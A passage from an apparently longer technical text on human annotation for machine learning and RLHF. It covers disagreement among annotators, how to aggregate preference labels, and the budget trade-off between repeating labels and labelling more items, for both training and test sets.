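Excluding weaker annotators doesn't always improve the model. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out people who agreed less with the researchers did not help. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than others, but still worth including. The bounds predict this for annotators who do better than a coin flip, provided the method doesn't give their labels too much weight.

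### When annotators want different things

So far, we have assumed that annotators differ only in skill, but they can also disagree because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets with several labels for each pair of answers and found conflicting preferences in 39% and 24% of the pairs. They studied 50 of these conflicting pairs from each dataset. Disagreement about how detailed an answer should be contributed to the conflict in 38% and 44% of them, while errors in the answers contributed in only 14% and 24%.

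Suppose that 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, and that nobody makes a mistake. Two people then agree 52% of the time, which the conversion would turn into 60% accuracy. Majority vote needs 133 labels to identify the more popular answer with a 1% chance of error. But if the model then always gives the short answer, 40% of people get the one they like less, no matter how many labels the developer buys.

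Estimating the size of the majority takes even more labels. The developer needs about 370 labels on that pair to estimate the 60% figure to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, whereas the chance of picking the less popular answer falls exponentially as labels are added.

The theory of annotator types can represent such groups, but it can reverse the minority's votes. If everyone picks the answer they prefer 90% of the time, and the majority's preference counts as the true answer, members of the minority are "right" only 10% of the time, so the maximum-likelihood rule reverses their votes. The bound for a 1% error is then 10 labels, compared with 356 for majority vote. This is a reasonable way to predict what the majority wants, but not to take everyone's wishes into account, because it would count a minority member's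 vote for the long answer as a vote for the short one.

These groups can be easier to find than groups that differ in skill. On pairs where the two groups want opposite things, two people agree 82% of the time if they are in the same group and 18% of the time if they are not. But agreement patterns cannot show which group the model should follow.

Some disagreement between annotators doesn't reflect stable preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (74%) than "slightly better" (59%). If they had a fixed preference on each pair and made independent mistakes, the 68% figure implies that they chose the answer they preferred about 80% of the time.

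Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check for such instability before deciding how to combine labels. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the prompts. This shows how much the choice of annotators can matter, but not that the new judgments are better.

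### Combining everyone's preferences or modelling groups

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right way to combine labels depends on why the developer collects them. If annotators are applying the developer's own standards to new cases, disagreement is mostly noise and a single combined label makes sense. The same can be true when they provide evidence about a fact. If the developer wants to know what a community finds offensive, the share of people on each side is part of the answer. Annotators could also be a representative group with the authority to decide how a model should behave. Majority rule is then a common way to settle disagreements, though its fairness needs a separate argument.

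Using one aggregate has practical advantages. A model needs some default behaviour, and pooling everyone's labels gives the most data for learning it. Training a separate model for each group requires enough labels from every group. *PLURAL* (2026) judged an earlier international dataset, PRISM, too small to train models for individual countries. Ghafouri and colleagues add that tailoring a model to individuals makes sense only if they have stable preferences.

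The case against a single aggregate is that it hides real conflicts. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. They then trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and it distinguished contested pairs from uncontested ones better, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

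A developer can also train on the share of people who prefer each answer. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split always gives a score difference of 0.41, whether the answers are nearly equal in quality or people feel strongly in opposite directions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) separates disagreement from average quality by adding yes-or-no labels on whether each answer meets a lower and a higher standard of quality.

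Other methods model the groups directly. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry models, one for each hidden group, and lets their weights depend on the prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) aims to infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) groups annotators with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each group, which improved win rates.

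The benefit of using a model with several specialised parts, rather than a single shared part, can depend on how varied the annotators are. *PrefMoE* (2026) tested both on simulated control tasks, increasing the number of annotators while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. The two models did about equally well with 10 annotators, but the specialised one did much better with 100, because the shared part had to fit too many conflicting preferences at once.

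A method that models groups can still work poorly for small ones. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that training a reward model for each group and then improving results for the worst-off group performed poorly when that group was a minority. Their alternative uses everyone's labels to learn what the groups' preferences have in common, and it raised win rates by up to 20%.

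## More labels per item or more items

The bounds concern how many labels are needed to make each item's combined label reliable. This number matters to a buyer who uses each item's label individually, such as a hospital deciding which scans need a second look. But a model in training learns each pattern from many items, so errors on individual items can cancel out. If 80 of 100 similar photographs have the right label, the model can learn the right answer for all 100. A buyer with a fixed budget can therefore choose between several labels for each item and single labels for more items.

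### What random errors cost a learner

Training can be seen as a search among rules. A rule f gives each item x an answer f(x) of +1 or −1. If y is the true answer, the average of y × f(x) over all items is 2 × accuracy − 1, so the most accurate rule has the highest average.

Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, regardless of the item. The observed label z equals y with probability 1−η and −y with probability η, so

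average of z × f(x) = (1−2η) × average of y × f(x).

Random errors in a fraction η of the labels multiply the differences between rules by 1−2η, but they don't change which rule is best. The random variation in an average over N items is still about 1/√N, so the buyer needs about 1/(1−2η)² times as many items to detect the differences equally well. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of the labels are wrong, 2.8 times when 20% are wrong and 25 times when 40% are wrong.

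This rule of thumb assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the item and its true answer, and that the errors are independent. It also assumes that the new items come from the same source as the old ones, and that the number of items is what limits the model. More items won't help a model that is too simple to represent the right answer.

When annotators differ, the number of items needed depends on whether the buyer knows each annotator's type. A learner that treats all labels alike needs 1/(average margin)² times as many items as it would with error-free labels, where an annotator's margin is 2p−1. A learner that weights each label by its annotator's margin needs only 1/κ times as many, where κ is the collective quality. For the hard items in the running example, these factors are 12.8 and 6.5, so knowing which annotators are specialists roughly halves the number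 of items needed.

### The choice at 80% accuracy

Suppose all annotators are 80% accurate and the buyer combines their labels by majority vote. If the combined label has accuracy q, each item is worth (2q−1)² perfectly labelled items. Dividing this value by the number of labels per item gives the information per label. The last column instead shows the value divided by the total cost of finding and labelling an item, assuming that finding one costs as much as ten labels.

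| Labels per item | Accuracy of combined label | Information per item | Information per label | Information per unit of cost, if an item costs ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.052 |
| 7 | 96.7% | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.051 |

If new items are free, one label per item is the best choice. Matching 10,000 perfect labels takes about 27,800 labels with one per item, but 47,800 with three per item. With three, giving unanimous items more weight than split ones raises the information per label only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.22.

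One label per item is better than three at any annotator accuracy above one half. Using three labels instead of one multiplies the margin 2q−1 by at most 1.5, but the margin would have to grow by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.73 to make up for having a third as many items. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves the corresponding inequality for any odd number of labels.

Whether to collect more labels per item or more items depends on the cost of a new item relative to a label. If annotators are 80% accurate, three labels per item are better than one when a new item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label, and five are better than three when it costs more than about 5.1 times as much. These thresholds are lower when annotators are less accurate. For three labels over one, the threshold is 0.7 times the cost of a label at 60% accuracy and 4.1 times at 90%.

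Rare items are an extreme case. If a hospital has only 100 scans of an unusual disease, it can't buy more at any price. With one label each, those scans are as useful as 36 perfectly labelled scans, and with five labels each, they are as useful as 78.

### Training on single labels

When each item has only one label, the buyer can't compare annotators on the same item, and the usual EM algorithm treats every annotator as perfect. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) gets around this by using a model trained on all the labels to link annotators who label similar items but never the same one.

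Their method first trains a model on the raw labels. It then treats the model's predictions as the true answers and estimates each annotator's accuracy from how often the annotator agrees with them. Finally, it retrains the model, weighting each possible answer by its probability given the labels and the estimated accuracies. If the first model is right 95% of the time and makes errors independently of the annotators, an annotator who is 80% accurate agrees with it on 77% of items, while a guesser agrees on 50%. A hundred labels per person are usually enough to tell the two apart. The method would fail if the first model memorised the labels, because every annotator would then appear perfect.

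The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 simulated annotators who either labeled perfectly or guessed. When 20% of the annotators were perfect, only 28% of the labels were right. For a fixed number of labels, the method still made the fewest errors with one label per image. But when the researchers used the standard EM algorithm to estimate the annotators' accuracies, going from one label per image to five improved the results. Single labels are a better choice if the training method can identify the accurate annotators.

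Experiments on ImageNet with 1.2 million simulated labels also favoured one label per image. Real annotators had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, and with a budget of 35,000 of their annotations, one per image again worked best. Better ways of combining labels made less difference on MS-COCO. With all nine or so annotations per image, the F₁ score was 0.433 for majority vote, 0.451 for the new method and 0.512 for a model trained on the final, checked labels.

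Khetan and colleagues also prove a bound on the model's error. Under this bound, single labels are better only if annotators are at least 82.5% accurate, just above the 80% in the worked example. With one label per item, the bound implies a factor of 1/(1−2η)⁴, or 7.7 times as many items at 80% accuracy, compared with 2.8 times under the rule of thumb. In the experiments, single labels worked best even when annotators were much less accurate.

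### Preference data

Language models can produce new pairs of answers cheaply, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that labelling a pair costs $0.10 to $0.70. This favours labelling more pairs once each, provided that the model trained on the labels can apply what it learns from some pairs to others.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) shows why this condition matters. In its example, annotators compare every pair among K answers, with n labels per pair. A reward model gives each answer one score, so all K−1 comparisons involving that answer help estimate it. A more general model, which can represent circular preferences such as A over B, B over C and C over A, has only the n labels on each pair to estimate the preference for that pair. The bound on its largest error is about √K times as large. To offset this with repeats, the buyer would need about K times as many labels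 per pair.

More pairs don't always help, however. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial dataset of *Skywork-Reward-V2* hardly improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. The rule of thumb can't explain this result if the errors are random and the labels are more accurate than guesses. The uncurated pairs may have contained systematic errors or little information useful for training.

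*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found a similar limit on five yes-or-no tasks, where good labels cost $1 each and weak ones $0.10. Weak labels alone were best for budgets up to $64, a mixture was best from $256 to $1,024, and good labels alone were best above that. Under the rule of thumb, weak labels would be best at every budget if they were more than 66% accurate. But once the buyer can afford enough good labels to train the model almost fully, more weak labels add little.

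Some developers collect several labels per item and keep only the items on which annotators agree. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots for social conversation, describes using this approach for deciding when a chatbot should produce an image. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time, they all agree on 52% of items, and their shared answer is right 98.5% of the time. But filtering this way yields 0.16 units of information per label, less than half as much as labeling each item once. Filtering makes more sense when split votes show that an item has no clear answer.

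*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared how much first and second labels on an item help predict other people's answers in three datasets, IEMOCAP, M3ED and EmoWOZ. The second label improved the predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. In all 15 settings tested, spreading a fixed budget over all the items worked better than concentrating it on a few, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

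The effort spent on each comparison can vary too. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies comparisons in which the preferred answer is the best of N candidates. It recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce and a smaller N with more comparisons when a language model can supply labels cheaply.

### How many raters a test set needs

Many developers collect more labels per item for test sets than for training sets because they want to measure performance reliably. Whether this is wise depends on what they want to measure.

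If the goal is to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers, Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is best for a large enough budget. Each item's label can favour the better classifier, with probability x, or the worse one, with probability y. With probability z, the two classifiers give the same answer and the label favours neither. The chance of choosing the wrong classifier after N items is at most

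(2√(xy) + z)ᴺ,

and no smaller factor works for large N. The first term has the same form as the Bhattacharyya coefficient, where x and y are p and 1−p.

For example, suppose two classifiers are 75% and 85% accurate and make independent errors, and annotators are 75% accurate. With 1,500 labels, the bound on the probability of choosing the wrong classifier is 0.3% with one label on each of 1,500 items and 2.5% with three labels on each of 500. The proof covers only large budgets, but single labels were also best in nearly five billion smaller cases checked by computer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), an earlier study of human ratings, likewise found that rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each.

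Single labels are less suitable for measuring a classifier's accuracy. If the labels are 80% accurate, a perfect classifier scores only 80%, and one that is 95% accurate scores 77%. These scores rank the classifiers correctly but are far too low. To correct them, the developer needs to know the labels' accuracy, which labeling a sample of items more than once can help estimate.

#### When the spread of opinion matters

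For questions such as whether a comment is offensive, a developer may want to know how well a model predicts the whole range of human answers. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated the choice between more ratings per item and more items, using distributions fitted to five sets of human ratings. One simulated model answered like the human raters, and the other was somewhat worse. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings that detected the difference between the models at the usual 5% significance level, and the best number of raters per item for that total. "Accuracy" compares only the most common answers, while "spread" compares the shares of all answers.

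| Ratings | Accuracy: total | Accuracy: raters per item | Spread: total | Spread: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

One or two raters per item were best for measuring accuracy on four of the five datasets, but the best number for measuring the spread of opinion was always at least 40. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) therefore advise adding items to measure agreement with the majority and adding raters, often more than ten per item, to measure the range of opinion.

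The exact numbers of raters in the simulation are a poor guide for a real test set. The best numbers for measuring the spread of opinion allow only one to eight items, too few to represent the questions a model faces in use. They work in the simulation because the second model is made worse in the same way on every item, whereas real models often fail on particular kinds of question. Each simulated model also gives as many answers per item as there are raters, so part of the benefit of adding raters comes from measuring the models' own randomness better.

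Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that, for numerical ratings, the choice also depends on the measure. More raters per item worked best for measuring the average distance between a model's ratings and people's, and a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. More items worked better for measuring the share of items on which one model came closer to people's ratings than the other. A small change in an item's average rating changes the average distance, but often doesn't change which model is closer on that item.

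These simulations treat every rating as coming from a new person. In practice, a strict rater is strict on many items, so the ratings contain less independent information than the same number of ratings from different people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling real ratings together with their raters. For toxic comments, which the same raters had labelled in batches of 20, the total number of ratings needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The researchers tried only a few totals, so the true increase could be from about twofold to tenfold.

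The follow-up also partly contradicts the earlier result for accuracy. One rater per item was still best for toxic comments, but 40 were best for DICES and 100 for D3code. The advice to collect one label per item for accuracy is therefore less certain for subjective questions than for questions with a true answer.

### Errors that do not average out

The rule of thumb can be badly wrong when errors are concentrated in one type of item. In the running example, 16.8% of single labels are wrong, which gives a factor of 2.3. But a model learns to answer hard items mainly from other hard items, where 36% of labels are wrong and the factor is 12.8. For easy items, the factor is only 1.7. A dataset sized by the overall error rate would contain less than a fifth of the hard items it needs.

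If most labels on a type of item are wrong, adding more items doesn't help. In the earlier dataset with 5% misleading items, 23% of single labels are wrong. Having 3.4 times as many items would make up for these errors if they were random, but four fifths of the labels on misleading items are wrong, so a model that can recognise that type learns to give the wrong answer. Correct labels on other items don't cancel these errors, and more data only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. Majority vote doesn't help either, so the buyer needs known answers or better annotators for that type.

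Repeated labels help when labels are better than guesses on every type of item but much less accurate on some. Suppose someone buying labels for the running example must choose between two models. Model A is right on all easy items and half the hard ones, for an overall error of 10%. Model B is right on 90% of easy items and all hard ones, for an error of 8%. But measured against one label per item, A scores 80.4% and B scores 77.1%, because B's advantage is on the hard items, where the labels are too noisy to show it fully.

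A larger test set would only make the buyer more confident in the wrong choice. With majority vote, B needs 21 labels per item to score higher, but three are enough if they come from specialists. Dorner and Hardt exclude such cases from their theorem by assuming that labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. They recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to check the instructions and the choice of annotators.

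### Repeats for measuring annotators

Labeling a small sample of items twice can also show how accurate the annotators are. If two people label each of 1,000 items and agree on 68%, the earlier conversion with the same assumptions gives an accuracy of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 82%. In a dataset of 100,000 items with one label each, these second labels would increase the total by only 1%.

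Measuring individual annotators requires many labels from each person, though not necessarily many on each item. The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons and 227 annotators, so even one label per comparison gives an average of 46 labels per annotator. *ResponseRank* trained on only part of this dataset and kept each annotator's comparisons together, because a random selection could have left some annotators with only one or two.

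With better knowledge of the annotators, a fixed number of labels can cover more items. In simulations with a budget of 15,000 labels, *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) used estimates of annotators' accuracy to decide when an image had enough labels. This made it possible to label about 23% to 50% more images.

Repeated judgments by the same person can also guide the choice of test items. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes only comparisons with a "much better" answer in its test set, because people were less consistent when they had called an answer only "slightly better". This makes the test labels more reliable, but the test no longer measures how well a model handles close calls.
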